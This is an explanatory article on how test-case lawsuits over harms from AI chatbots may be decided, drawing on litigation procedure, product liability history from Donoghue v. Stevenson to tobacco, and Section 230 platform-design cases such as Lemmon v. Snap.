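# Test-case litigation over harms caused by AI systems: duty, causation, and whether a model's output is a product or speech

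## What a test case is and what it can decide

A test case is a lawsuit that someone brings or supports mainly to obtain a ruling that will govern later disputes. The claimant (the person or body that sues) usually wants a remedy too, most often money. Test cases over artificial intelligence concern harm from general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Claimants allege that a model's output (the text, image or action it produces) contributed to a suicide, helped someone plan an attack or spread a falsehood about a named person. Courts decide these claims largely with rules that earlier judges developed for cars, medicines and newspapers, and much of the argument is about which of those rules fit.

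Courts have no separate procedure for test cases. Vose (1986) observes in *Test Case* that the US Supreme Court has never defined the term. The Court does not need to, because federal courts may decide only actual disputes between particular parties, whatever the motive behind them. A claimant therefore needs a real injury and somebody to sue, and cannot ask a judge an abstract question.

Lawyers also use the wider term "strategic litigation". In *Strategic Litigation in EU Law*, Cebulak, Morvillo and Salomon (2025) apply it to any legal action that pursues social, political or economic ends beyond the case itself, including actions brought by companies. They report that corporate actors brought more than 30% of climate cases between 1993 and 2022. An AI company that wants a court to declare model output protected speech has as much reason to look for a good test case as a bereaved family's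 lawyers do.

### Planned, adopted and accidental test cases

Some organisers design the case before anyone has sued. In 1917 David Clark, acting for southern cotton manufacturers, set out to overturn the Keating-Owen Act, a federal ban on interstate shipment of certain goods from plants that employed children. A lawyer had advised the manufacturers to file where the judge was "a man of known courage". Clark raised money, found such a judge in North Carolina and prepared four possible cases, from which lawyers in New York picked the best. The claimant, Dagenhart, had two young sons working in a mill. The mill announced that it would dismiss under-age workers once the Act took effect, and Dagenhart sued to keep his sons' earnings. Vose calls the Dagenharts and the mill "mere figureheads". The judge struck down the Act, and the Supreme Court agreed in 1918.

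More often a person sues for reasons of their own and an organisation adopts the case later, supplying lawyers, money or a supporting brief. For *How Planned Is "Planned Litigation"?*, Wasby (1984) interviewed lawyers who had worked on race cases with the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, and with its Legal Defense Fund from the late 1960s to the early 1980s. Wasby found that much of the groups' litigation grew out of whatever cases reached them, under pressure from circumstances and limited resources, despite their reputation for carefully planned campaigns. Government lawyers defending the Wagner Act, the labour law of 1935, had a master plan but carried it out by choosing from the cases they already had.

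Some landmark rulings come about by accident. In 1934 Harry Tompkins was walking home on a footpath beside railroad tracks in Pennsylvania when an open door on a passing train struck him and severed his arm. Pennsylvania's courts treated people on such paths as trespassers, to whom a railroad owed almost no duty of care. Tompkins therefore sued in a federal court in New York, where judges could apply a "general" law of their own making, and a jury awarded him $30,000. The railroad asked the Supreme Court only for an exception to that practice, but the Court abolished it and told federal judges to apply state law. Neither side had sought this, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Erie Railroad Co. v. Tompkins (1938)*. The case went back to the appeals court, which applied Pennsylvania law and found that the railroad owed Tompkins no duty, so he received nothing.

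### What each stage of a claim can settle

A civil claim begins with a complaint, in which the claimant makes unproven allegations about the injury and how the defendant caused it, and asks for a remedy. In federal court the defendant generally has 21 days to answer, according to the U.S. Courts guide for journalists, but can first file a motion to dismiss (in California's state courts, a demurrer). The judge then assumes that the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would legally entitle the claimant to a remedy.

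If a judge grants a motion to dismiss, the claim ends and the claimant can appeal. If the judge denies it, the claim goes on, but the judge has not found that the defendant did anything wrong or that the product harmed anyone. The defendant must then normally wait until the case is over to appeal. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida case over a chatbot app, the judge let product claims proceed in 2025 and refused the defendants an early appeal, and the parties settled in January 2026 (Rinkerman, *New Trends in Potential Liabilities of Generative AI Developers and Providers*, 2026).

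If the claim survives, each side must disclose evidence to the other through documents and sworn testimony, a stage American lawyers call discovery. Discovery settles no point of law, but it may be a claimant's only way to obtain an AI company's internal safety tests and staff warnings. The public does not automatically see this evidence, because lawyers take the testimony outside open court and the material they exchange is not part of the trial record.

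Either party can then ask for summary judgment. The judge grants it if no factual dispute needs a trial and the law clearly favours one side, and can grant it on only some of the issues. The judge can decide at this stage whether a duty of care existed, because that is a question of law. Causation more often depends on disputed facts, which a jury decides. A federal civil jury has six to twelve members, who must agree unanimously unless the parties accept less. The claimant has to show that the claim is more likely true than not. The verdict settles responsibility and damages between these parties and sets no rule for other cases, but lawyers with similar cases will use it to estimate what their own claims are worth. On appeal, higher-court judges review the trial judge's decisions on the law and largely accept the findings of fact.

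Federal district courts closed 407,379 civil cases in the year to 30 September 2025, and only 1,681 of them (0.4%) reached trial, according to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken*. The share in 1990 was 4.3%, according to a companion table, *Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*. One category of personal-injury claims between citizens of different states lowers the 2025 share, because it accounted for 162,125 of the closed cases but just 115 of the trials. Without it, the share would be about 0.6%. The number of trials also fell, from 9,263 in 1990 to 1,681 in 2025. Many of the cases that did not reach trial were settled, often on secret terms, and a settlement decides no question of law.

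### Which rulings bind other courts

A trial judge's ruling can persuade other judges but cannot compel them. *Which Court Is Binding?* (Wayne, Painter and Mayer, 2025) states that decisions of federal district courts, the trial level, never bind any other court. The Supreme Court observed in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011) that such a decision does not bind even the same judge in a different case. Binding precedent comes from higher courts. A federal court of appeals binds the district courts in its own region but not other courts of appeals. The Supreme Court binds every court on federal law, but it hears argument in fewer than 100 cases a year, according to U.S. Courts, so the regional court of appeals makes the final ruling in most federal disputes.

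Each state has its own trial courts and usually its own appeal courts, and a federal appeals court cannot bind them, even those in the same city. This matters for AI claims because tort law, the law of compensation for wrongful injury, is mostly state law. Federal judges must follow that state law because of Erie Railroad v. Tompkins, the 1938 case in which the Supreme Court wrote, "There is no federal general common law". The passage, reprinted by the National Constitution Center, mentions torts by name. A federal judge in Florida who hears a claim against a chatbot company must therefore apply Florida law as best the judge can determine it, and Florida's supreme court may later say that the judge misread it. Judges in California and Texas would also be free to disagree with a Florida ruling on whether a chatbot is a product.

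### Why repeat players settle

*Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, a 1974 paper by the legal scholar Marc Galanter, gives a reason to expect precedents to favor repeat players, who face many similar cases over time, over one-shotters, who sue or defend rarely. An accident victim is a one-shotter, and the insurance company on the other side is a repeat player. The victim has nearly everything at stake in the present case, so a good settlement offer is worth more to them than a good rule for future victims. The insurer has little at stake in any one case but a lot at stake in the rule.

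Suppose a company faces 50 similar claims and believes that losing an appeal in one of them would add $1 million to the cost of each of the other 49. If it puts the chance of that loss at 40%, avoiding the appeal is worth 0.4 × $49 million, or $19.6 million, on top of what it would pay to settle the claim alone. The claimant would receive none of that $19.6 million by winning the appeal, so they have good reason to accept a share of it in a settlement. The company therefore settles cases likely to produce rules that hurt it and fights those likely to produce rules that help it. Galanter argued that, over the years, this makes precedent more favourable to repeat players even if no judge favours them.

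Galanter presented this as conjecture and qualified it. Disputes about what the rule should be are a small part of litigation. Company staff sometimes fight a case that the company should settle, because settling would damage their careers. Claimants' lawyers who share information can also learn from settlements, as Galanter had heard they did in car-accident work. His best figures concern the US government. At the time, it took only about a tenth of its appealable defeats to the Supreme Court, while its opponents took nearly half of theirs, and it won about 70% of the appeals it brought. This is consistent with selective appealing, but good lawyers and sympathetic judges would produce the same pattern.

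An AI company with a billion users is clearly a repeat player in litigation, unlike a bereaved parent who sues it. A test case puts a repeat player on the claimant's side too, such as a campaign group or a law firm with many similar clients, like the firms in the coordinated ChatGPT cases in California. But the case may still end without a ruling the backer may want, because the client decides whether to accept a settlement offer.

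### Negligence and strict product liability

Most claims that a model caused physical harm rest on one of two legal theories, or both. The table uses the elements given in the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023).

| | Negligence | Strict product liability |
|---|---|---|
| Who can be liable | Anyone who owed the claimant a duty of care | A commercial seller of products of that kind |
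| What went wrong | The defendant failed to take the care that the duty required | The product was defective when the defendant sold it |
| Is carelessness necessary? | Yes | No |
| Injury | A kind of harm that the law recognises; lost income alone is often not enough | Harm to a person or to property |
| Causation | The breach caused the injury | The defect caused the injury |

Causation has two parts. Factual causation is missing if the injury would have happened anyway. Proximate causation is a policy limit on liability. The link to the injury must be direct enough for liability to be fair, and a defendant typically does not pay for injuries that nobody could have foreseen.

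The right-hand column depends mostly on the meaning of "defective". Many American courts take their definition from the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a summary of product law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. The summary has force only where a state's courts adopt it. Its text, set out in Open Casebook's *Products Liability*, lists three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in a bottle. A warning defect is a lack of reasonable instructions or warnings. A design defect exists where a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe.

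That last test, the Restatement's, looks much like negligence because it depends on foresight and reasonableness, and some lawyers complain that it makes strict liability no longer strict. It also requires a claimant to name the change that the company should have made. *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), a defence-side analysis in Law360, lists feasible alternative design among the points that still limit claims against chatbot makers. Other courts ask whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Claimants commonly plead both negligence and strict liability. The complaint in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*, which a victim's family filed in May 2026 over a shooting at Florida State University, alleges negligence, defective design and failure to warn.

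### Speech, Section 230 and the two meanings of "speaker"

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids government to abridge the freedom of speech. It can apply to private lawsuits because an award of damages is a court order, and courts are part of government. The amendment can therefore defeat a claim that state tort law would allow. Defamation claims, for example, penalise a defendant for the content of a statement, so the Constitution limits when they can succeed. The amendment also protects the audience. Character Technologies argued in January 2025 that damages for a chatbot's words would restrict the public's right to receive protected speech. These protections are not absolute, and courts do award damages for some false or dangerous statements.

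Section 230, a federal statute of 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a libel on a forum, the victim can sue the user but generally cannot sue the forum. It is unclear whether a sentence that a company's model generated in response to a user's question counts as information from someone else. The family's complaint in *Joshi* argues against this defence in advance.

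"Speaker" means someone who must answer for a statement in liability law, and someone whose expression the First Amendment protects in constitutional law. A newspaper that prints a libel is a speaker in both senses. But a forum can escape liability for a user's post without the post becoming the forum's own expression, and readers' right to receive a text may protect it even where nobody claims to have written it. An AI company would like its model's output to be constitutionally protected and would prefer not to be liable when that output libels somebody, but a ruling on one of these points does not decide the other.

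Unless Section 230 bars the claim, a court hearing a test case over harm from a model faces four questions. The claimant must win on the second and fourth, and on either the first or the third, depending on the legal theory.

1. Is the model, or the app built around it, a product? State law governs, and without a yes there is no strict product liability.
2. Does the First Amendment protect the output against an award of damages? This is federal law, and the only one of the four that the US Supreme Court could settle for the whole country.
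3. Did the company owe a duty of care to the person who suffered the harm, who may never have used the model? Judges answer this under state law.
4. Did the defect or the carelessness cause the harm, when a human being made a decision between the output and the injury? This too is state law, and usually a matter for the jury.

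## What earlier product and tobacco cases show about changing the law

Long before chatbots existed, judges had to decide whether a manufacturer owes a duty of care to a stranger, and whether it must pay for a defect without proof of carelessness. British and American courts answered yes to both questions between 1916 and 1963, in cases about a car, a power tool and two bottled drinks. Smokers sued cigarette makers for some forty years, and nearly all of them lost. Few of the claimants in either group of cases had set out to change the law.

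### The snail in the bottle

On 26 August 1928 a friend bought May Donoghue, a Glasgow woman with very little money, ice cream and ginger beer at a café in Paisley. Donoghue claimed that after she had drunk some of the ginger beer, her friend poured out the rest and a decomposed snail floated from the bottle, and that she suffered shock and severe gastro-enteritis. She had no contract with the café owner, because her friend had paid, and the owner could not have seen a snail through the opaque glass. The only party left to sue was the manufacturer, David Stevenson.

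The law was against Donoghue when *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932) reached the House of Lords. Stevenson's lawyers stated the general rule that a manufacturer's duty of care extended only to people who had bought from him under a contract. The two exceptions were articles dangerous in themselves and articles the manufacturer knew to be dangerous. The leading authority was *Winterbottom v. Wright*, an 1842 case about a mail coach that broke down. One of the judges in that case warned that if the law went one step beyond the parties to a contract, "there is no reason why we should not go fifty".

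Donoghue's solicitor, Walter Leechman, knew the rule well because he had acted for customers who said they had found mice in their ginger beer. Scotland's Court of Session rejected their claims on 20 March 1929, and Leechman issued Donoghue's writ on 9 April. Her barristers later conceded that her case was legally the same as the mouse cases and that she was in effect appealing against that ruling.

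The timing has made some lawyers suspect that the claim was invented. Dilworth (2022), in *The snail that never was*, points out that a dead snail starts to stink within about a day, yet nobody in the café seems to have smelt anything. Stevenson's senior barrister also wrote afterwards that he might have won on whether there was a snail at all. This is weak evidence. Donoghue dated her hospital treatment to September 1928, six months before the mouse cases failed, as Taylor (1991) relates in *Mrs. Donoghue's Journey*, although no court tested that date. More probably, Leechman wanted to overturn the rule and already had a suitable client when he lost those cases. On that view, he adopted her existing grievance as a test case.

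Donoghue could not have paid for her appeal to the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. Leechman and her barristers worked without a fee, but an appellant also had to give security for the other side's costs. Donoghue swore that she was "very poor" and not worth five pounds. Her minister and two church elders certified her poverty, and in March 1931 the House let her appeal as a pauper, without security. American federal courts still call this status *in forma pauperis* when they excuse a claimant from fees.

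Stevenson had asked the courts to dismiss the claim before any trial, so the judges had to assume that everything Donoghue alleged was true. Her barristers asked for a narrow rule that a manufacturer who sells food or drink in a form nobody can inspect must take reasonable care that it is fit to consume. On 26 May 1932 the judges ruled for her by three to two, and the majority adopted a rule close to the one her barristers had proposed. Lord Atkin also stated a much broader principle, that people must take reasonable care not to injure their "neighbours", meaning anyone so closely affected by an act that the person doing it ought to have them in mind. Taylor insists that the decision established only the narrower rule about products, but later courts based much of the modern law of negligence on the broader principle.

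Donoghue's junior barrister, Milligan, recalled in *The Junior's Notebook* that the ruling only gave her a chance to prove that Stevenson had been negligent and had caused her injury. Stevenson died in November 1932, two months before the hearing on the facts, and his executors settled in December 1934, so she never had to prove either. Accounts put the sum at £100 or £200, against the £500 she had claimed. Milligan remembered that Donoghue had begun to feel important and held out for more until her lawyers persuaded her to settle. If Stevenson had offered £200 in 1929, there would probably have been no ruling. He chose to contest the legal question because a recent precedent favoured him, and this gave Leechman the appeal he needed.

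### From carelessness to strict liability

New York's highest court had already taken a similar step in 1916, and Lord Macmillan, one of the three judges in Donoghue's majority, cited its decision. Donald MacPherson bought a Buick from a dealer. A wheel made of defective wood collapsed while he was in the car, and the collapse threw him out. Buick, which had bought the wheel from another company and had not inspected it, argued that it owed a duty only to the dealer.

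Cardozo (1916), writing for the majority in *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co*, rejected that argument. He held that a manufacturer must make a product carefully, whatever the contracts say, if the product is reasonably certain to endanger life and limb when negligently made and the manufacturer knows that people other than the buyer will use it without new tests. He presented this rule as following naturally from earlier New York cases about a mislabelled poison, a painter's scaffold and an exploding coffee urn. He wrote of the holding, "That is as far as we are required to go", and left open whether the company that made the wheel would also be liable.

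*MacPherson* was probably a smaller step than the revolution law schools usually teach. For *A Revisionist History of Products Liability*, the legal historian Alexandra Lahav read reported state cases from 1850 to 1916. She found that appeal courts consistently let people sue the manufacturers of products that injured them, whether or not they had bought from the manufacturer, and that only a small minority of courts required a contract. The point was still open to argument in New York, where the chief judge dissented in *MacPherson* because he thought the state's law limited liability to the immediate buyer. MacPherson himself appears to have wanted only compensation, and it was Buick that took the case to the state's highest court.

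A claimant still had to prove carelessness, which is hard for someone who has never seen inside the factory. Gladys Escola, a waitress in California, was putting Coca-Cola bottles into a refrigerator when one exploded and cut her hand deeply. According to *Strict Products Liability Unbound*, a history of the case, she received $42.60 in workers' compensation, and a jury then awarded her $2,900 against the bottling company. Her lawyers could not identify a particular act of negligence, so they relied on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), a doctrine that lets a jury infer carelessness from an accident that does not normally happen without it. In *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), Chief Justice Gibson upheld the award on that ground.

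Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but wrote a separate opinion, which no other judge joined. He argued that a manufacturer should be liable for injuries from a defective product even if it had taken every care. He reasoned that manufacturers can foresee some hazards and guard against their recurrence, while the public cannot. An injury may ruin the victim, but the manufacturer can insure against the risk and spread the cost among its customers. Traynor added that courts were already close to strict liability, because juries could infer negligence even after a company had shown how careful it was, and he thought it better to impose that liability openly.

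Traynor had to wait 19 years for a majority. In 1955, William Greenman's wife gave him a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe. Two years later, a piece of wood flew out of the machine and struck him on the forehead. A jury awarded him $65,000, and the manufacturer argued on appeal that he had not given notice of a broken warranty as promptly as the law of sales required. Traynor (1963), in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.*, held that this notice rule did not apply between a consumer and a manufacturer who had never dealt with each other. That was enough to reject the manufacturer's argument, but he went on to hold, for a unanimous court, that a manufacturer is strictly liable in tort if it markets a product knowing that people will use it without inspecting it for defects, and a defect injures someone.

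By then, adopting the rule was a much smaller step than it would have been in 1944. Traynor could cite decisions from around the country that had reached similar results by stretching warranty law, in cases about products including tyres, vaccines and hair dye. He referred readers to his own opinion in *Escola* and an article by William Prosser, the leading American scholar of tort law, for the reasons behind the rule. If anyone planned *Greenman* as a test case, the evidence suggests it was more likely the judge than the claimant. The only outside lawyers listed in the case report supported the manufacturer.

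Prosser also led the drafting of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an earlier edition of the American Law Institute's summary. His first draft of section 402A imposed strict liability only for food, and the next added products for intimate bodily use. After *Greenman* he extended it to all products. The final text, published in 1965, made a commercial seller liable for physical harm from any product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user, even if the seller had taken all possible care and had no contract with the user. Most states adopted it or something close to it within about a decade. The California rule spread to most of the country because a respected private body recommended it and state courts agreed.

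### Three waves of tobacco litigation

The same section 402A did not help smokers, since its official commentary stated that good tobacco is not unreasonably dangerous merely because smoking may be harmful. On that view, ordinary cigarettes were not defective, regardless of how many smokers died from them.

Smokers began suing in 1954, after the first widely reported evidence that cigarettes cause lung cancer. Industry and claimants' lawyers estimated that courts disposed of nearly 150 tobacco suits in the 1950s and 1960s, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *The Second Wave of Tobacco Litigation*. Only 10 or 15 produced a verdict or a ruling, always for the industry. Most of the other claimants gave up, discouraged by defeats elsewhere or by the companies' legal resources. As repeat players, the companies refused to settle even when a trial would cost more than the claim was worth,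 because a reputation for never paying deterred other lawyers from suing.

A second wave of tobacco suits began in 1983. Claimants' lawyers could now use strict product liability and new research on nicotine addiction, and nearly 150 suits were pending within a few years. But as the public learned more about the dangers of smoking, juries had more reason to blame smokers for taking the risk. *Tobacco Litigation Trials* puts the number of personal-injury suits from the mid-1950s to the late 1980s at between 300 and 800. Fewer than 30 went to trial, and appeal courts reversed the few verdicts that claimants won.

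The best-known of those wins was *Cipollone v. Liggett Group*, which Rose Cipollone, a New Jersey smoker with lung cancer, filed in 1983. She died the next year, and her family continued the case. In 1988 a jury found that Liggett had promised in its early advertising that its cigarettes were safe, and awarded her husband $400,000. It was a smoker's first trial win in more than 30 years of litigation, according to the American Museum of Tort Law's *Taking on Big Tobacco*. The jury also put 80% of the responsibility on Cipollone. An appeal court set the award aside in 1990 and ordered a new trial. In 1992 the US Supreme Court held that the federal law on cigarette warnings blocked some of the family's claims but allowed others, including fraud.

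The family then dropped the case. By most estimates, their lawyers had already spent more than $2 million in time and expenses by the end of the trial. A customary one-third share of the award would have brought them about $133,000, but they received nothing. The companies had intended such losses. A lawyer for another cigarette maker, R. J. Reynolds, wrote in an internal memo that the industry won these cases by making its opponents spend all their money. *Cipollone* lost money for the lawyers who brought it but still influenced the law, because lawyers in the 1990s relied on the fraud and conspiracy claims that the Supreme Court had allowed.

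Two things changed in the third wave of tobacco cases, which began in 1994. First, plaintiffs had new evidence. Merrell Williams, a paralegal, had secretly copied thousands of pages from the files of the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, and that year the copies reached journalists and researchers. They showed that company lawyers and scientists had privately discussed nicotine as addictive decades earlier. A jury that might have blamed a smoker for ignoring a known danger now had to consider that the manufacturer had known more and hidden it.

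The claimant also changed. Mississippi sued in 1994 to recover what it had spent on treating sick smokers, and most other states followed. The companies could not easily argue that a state, unlike a smoker, had accepted the risk. A state could also afford to continue, especially when private law firms advanced the costs in return for a share of any recovery. Minnesota's suit forced the companies to hand over millions more pages of documents. Four states settled separately for about $40 billion. In November 1998 the other 46 reached the Master Settlement Agreement, under which the companies would pay about $206 billion over 25 years and accept limits on their marketing, including an end to billboard advertising. Few appeal courts had ruled by then on whether a state could recover these costs. In 1996 Florida's supreme court largely upheld the statute behind that state's suit, but in *State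 ex rel. Miller v. Philip Morris* (1998) Iowa's supreme court rejected the claims that Iowa had based on judge-made law.

Individual smokers began to win as well. In 2001 Brown & Williamson paid about $1.1 million to Grady Carter, a Florida smoker, the first such payment by a cigarette company to survive its appeals. *Engle* was a class action for all sick smokers in Florida. In 2006 the state's supreme court broke up the class and overturned damages of $145 billion, but it kept the findings that smoking was addictive and caused cancer and that the companies had hidden the truth. Former class members could rely on those findings in their own suits. More than 9,000 did, and claimants won most of the cases that went to trial, according to BloombergQuint's *Tobacco Liability Suits Are Still Smoldering in the Courts*. Florida is unusual in this. Henderson and Twerski's *Reaching Equilibrium in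 Tobacco Litigation* lists class actions for individual injuries among the kinds of tobacco claim that are no longer viable.

### Doubts about what courts can change

Litigation did not have a deep effect on tobacco control until about 1994, according to HHS, the US health department. By then smoking had been declining for years. About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965 and about 25% in 1997, and no cigarette company paid damages to an individual smoker during that period. Health warnings, taxes, advertising restrictions and changing social norms must account for most of the decline.

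In *The Hollow Hope* (1991), the political scientist Gerald Rosenberg argued that American courts can almost never bring about significant social reform by themselves, because judges are reluctant to go far beyond existing law, depend on the goodwill of the other branches of government, and have few means of enforcing their orders. His main example was school segregation. Ten years after the Supreme Court declared it unconstitutional in *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), only about 1% of Black children in the South attended school with white children. The figure passed 90% by the early 1970s, after Congress had made federal money conditional on desegregation. Rosenberg also thought litigation can do harm by drawing money and talent away from politics.

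His critics replied that he looked for the effects of court rulings in too few places. David Garrow, a historian of the civil rights movement, argued in 1994 that *Brown* had encouraged the activists who organised the Montgomery bus boycott a year later. In *Rights at Work* (1994), Michael McCann studied campaigns for equal pay for women's jobs. The campaigners lost important cases, but the suits gave them publicity, helped them recruit, and put employers under enough pressure to raise some wages.

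The objection about enforcement applies less to tort law. A school board could ignore *Brown* for years, but a court can seize the assets of a company that does not pay damages. Rosenberg accepted that courts do better when incentives or costs push people to comply, and damages are one such cost. The tobacco settlement also led manufacturers to raise the price of a pack by 45 cents almost immediately. But further change still depended on politics. A broader settlement, which would have given the federal government authority over nicotine, needed an act of Congress and failed in the Senate in 1998. Congress did not pass a law to regulate tobacco products until 2009.

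### A checklist for a proposed test case

Six conditions recur in these histories. They come from cases that people remember, and many forgotten suits must have met most of these conditions and still failed. The list is therefore more useful for finding weaknesses in a proposed case than for predicting a win.

1. **Sympathetic facts.** The injury is easy to understand, and the claimant did little to bring it about.
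2. **A small legal step.** A judge can rule for the claimant by extending existing decisions slightly.
3. **A repeat-player lawyer.** The lawyer has fought similar cases and cares about the rule.
4. **Documents.** There is evidence of what the company knew.
5. **Money to last.** The claimant's side can survive years of motions and appeals.
6. **A route to appeal.** The legal question is likely to reach a court that can make binding precedent.

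| | Sympathetic facts | Small step | Repeat-player lawyer | Documents | Money to last | Route to appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Donoghue* | Yes | As argued, yes | Yes | Not needed | Unpaid lawyers, pauper status | Yes |
| *MacPherson* | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Not needed | Enough | Yes |
| *Escola* | Yes | Yes for the majority, no for Traynor | Yes | Not needed | Enough | Yes |
| *Greenman* | Yes | Yes, by 1963 | Unclear | A sales brochure | Enough | Yes |
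| *Cipollone* | Partly | Partly | Yes | Some | No | Yes |
| State tobacco suits | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Most settled first |

The cases that did the most to change the law needed almost no internal documents. Courts could decide the legal questions on simple facts or, in *Donoghue*, on facts that nobody had proved. The state tobacco suits had the best documents and produced the most money, but most of them settled before an appeal court could rule on their legal theory. Documents seem to matter most where the defendant can blame the claimant or deny knowing of the danger, and they increase the size of a settlement at least as much as the chance of a precedent.

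A small step also lets a court see where the new rule stops. Cardozo and Donoghue's barristers both offered such a rule, which answered the old fear that one step would lead to fifty. Traynor's 1944 proposal had no clear stopping point within the existing cases, and he got no votes for it until other courts had taken the steps in between.

A backer can supply money and an experienced lawyer but cannot guarantee an appeal, because the parties may settle first, as they did in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

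## How claimants got past the legal protection of online platforms

Under Section 230, a person harmed by a user's post usually cannot recover from the online platform that carried it. Claimants' lawyers responded by suing over the design of the platform, arguing that an app maker owes the same care in design as a car maker. One federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2019, and another accepted it in 2021. In 2026 juries in two states found against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and Meta agreed to pay 47 states $17 billion.

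### A dating app and a speed filter

Matthew Herrick's former boyfriend set up fake profiles in Herrick's name on Grindr, a gay dating app, and used them to send strangers to Herrick's home and workplace. Herrick said he had asked Grindr for help dozens of times, according to the internet-law scholar Eric Goldman's *Important Section 230 Ruling from the Second Circuit*. Herrick sued Grindr in January 2017, and that same day a New York judge ordered the company to disable the accounts. Grindr moved the case to federal court, where a new judge refused to extend the order.

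Herrick's lawyers then added claims for product liability and negligent design. They said Grindr was defective because it lacked safety features to stop one person from impersonating another. They also wanted a ruling that would apply beyond their client's case. Goldberg (2019), one of the lawyers, wrote in *Herrick v. Grindr* that the issue was whether Section 230 had any meaningful limits.

In *Herrick v. Grindr LLC* (2019), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, rejected the theory. Under the court's three-part test, Section 230 protects a defendant if it runs an online service, the claim rests on information that someone else provided, and the claim would treat the defendant as that information's publisher or speaker. Grindr plainly ran an online service. The missing safety features mattered to Herrick only because they would have made it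 harder for his former boyfriend to post the profiles, or easier for Grindr to remove them. Deciding whether to remove a post is what publishers do, so the court held that the design claim was really a complaint about content.

Herrick also argued that Grindr created its own content by tracking users' locations. The court answered that the location data must have come from the former boyfriend, since Herrick had closed his account more than a year before the harassment began. Because of the same timing, the court rejected his claim that Grindr should have warned him, as a warning when he joined in 2011 would not have changed what another person did years later. The ruling was a summary order, which has no force as precedent, and the Supreme Court refused to hear the case in a one-line order, *Herrick v. Grindr LLC* (2019).

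The facts better supported the claim of two Wisconsin couples whose sons, aged 17 and 20, died in a car crash in May 2017. The car reached 123 miles an hour before it left the road and hit a tree, killing both passengers and the 17-year-old driver. Minutes earlier, the older passenger had opened Snapchat and used its Speed Filter, which prints the user's current speed on a photo or video. Snapchat gave users trophies and other rewards without explaining how to earn them, and many users suspected that a picture taken at 100 miles an hour would earn one. The parents alleged that Snapchat's owner, Snap, knew of this suspicion from news reports, a petition, an earlier lawsuit and at least three other accidents.

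A trial judge dismissed their claim under Section 230. The Ninth Circuit's *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021) reversed that decision, using essentially the same test as the New York court. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, took it in three steps:

1. **Is Snap an online service?** Yes, and nobody disputed it.
2. **Does the claim treat Snap as a publisher?** No. The parents relied on a manufacturer's duty to design a reasonably safe product. Snap could have met that duty without altering anything its users posted.
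3. **Does the claim rest on information from someone else?** No. Snap itself had built the filter and the reward system.

Snap objected that the filter was only useful for telling other people how fast you were going, so the claim depended on users' messages. The court accepted that publishing users' content is a factual cause of almost everything that happens on Snapchat. But Section 230 only protects a company from claims that blame it for publishing, and the parents did not blame Snap for that. They wrote in their complaint, "Obviously, no one is harmed by the post," referring to the last message.

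Herrick lost and the parents won because Grindr would have had to block or delete profiles that someone else had written, while Snap could have removed its own speedometer without changing any user's photographs. The boys would also have been in the same danger if nobody had received their last message, whereas Herrick would not have been harassed without the fake profiles. He would probably have lost in the Ninth Circuit too, since *Lemmon* distinguished earlier claims that ultimately depended on a third party's content.

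Later claimants sometimes overlook a limit in *Lemmon*. In a footnote, the judges said that the parents could not have held Snap liable for showing the boys other users' pictures of dangerous driving, even if those pictures had encouraged the boys. In *The Ninth Circuit's Confusing Ruling Over Snapchat's Speed Filter*, Goldman (2021) thought the case could mean that Section 230 never applies to design claims. He thought it more likely that the protection still applies whenever the alleged defect causes harm by leading users to produce content, which would cover most lawsuits. He also expected the parents to lose when the case returned to the lower court, because the judges had not decided whether the filter caused the crash.

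### Recommendations as the platform's own speech

*Lemmon* is less useful to a claimant when the danger is in a video that another user made. TikTok's "For You" page shows each user a stream of videos that the company's software picks. When Nylah Anderson was ten, it showed her a dangerous stunt that viewers were supposed to copy. She copied it and died. Her mother alleged that TikTok knew the stunt was spreading and that its software was recommending it to children.

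In *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (2024), the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, let claims based on TikTok's recommendations proceed because it considered the recommendations TikTok's own speech. It relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a First Amendment case decided that July about state laws restricting how platforms moderate posts. In *Moody*, the Supreme Court said that a platform creates its own expressive product when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own editorial judgments. The Third Circuit reasoned that if the selection is the platform's speech under the First Amendment, it cannot be information "provided by another" under Section 230.

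The step from the First Amendment to Section 230 is questionable, since a company can be a speaker for constitutional purposes without being legally responsible for what it passes on. McBrien (2024) made a similar criticism in *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group that welcomed the result. Judge Paul Matey, who wrote separately in *Anderson*, reached much of the same result without relying on *Moody*. He read Section 230 as protecting TikTok when it hosts a video, but not when it knowingly distributes and recommends one it knows could be harmful.

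The majority also kept its ruling narrow. TikTok had conceded that its software was indistinguishable from the kind in *Moody*, and the girl had not searched for the video. The judges said that if she had, TikTok might have looked more like a repository of other people's content. They acknowledged that their decision might conflict with earlier ones from several other circuits, including the Second and the Ninth, which had treated recommendations as part of publishing.

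### The first social media addiction trial

By then thousands of families, school districts and states had sued Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap, alleging that their apps addict children. Many of the federal cases went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers in Oakland, California, and a group of state-court cases went to Judge Carolyn Kuhl in Los Angeles. Judge Kuhl's court held the first trial. It was a bellwether, in which one case from a large group is tried early to show how juries respond and what the other cases may be worth.

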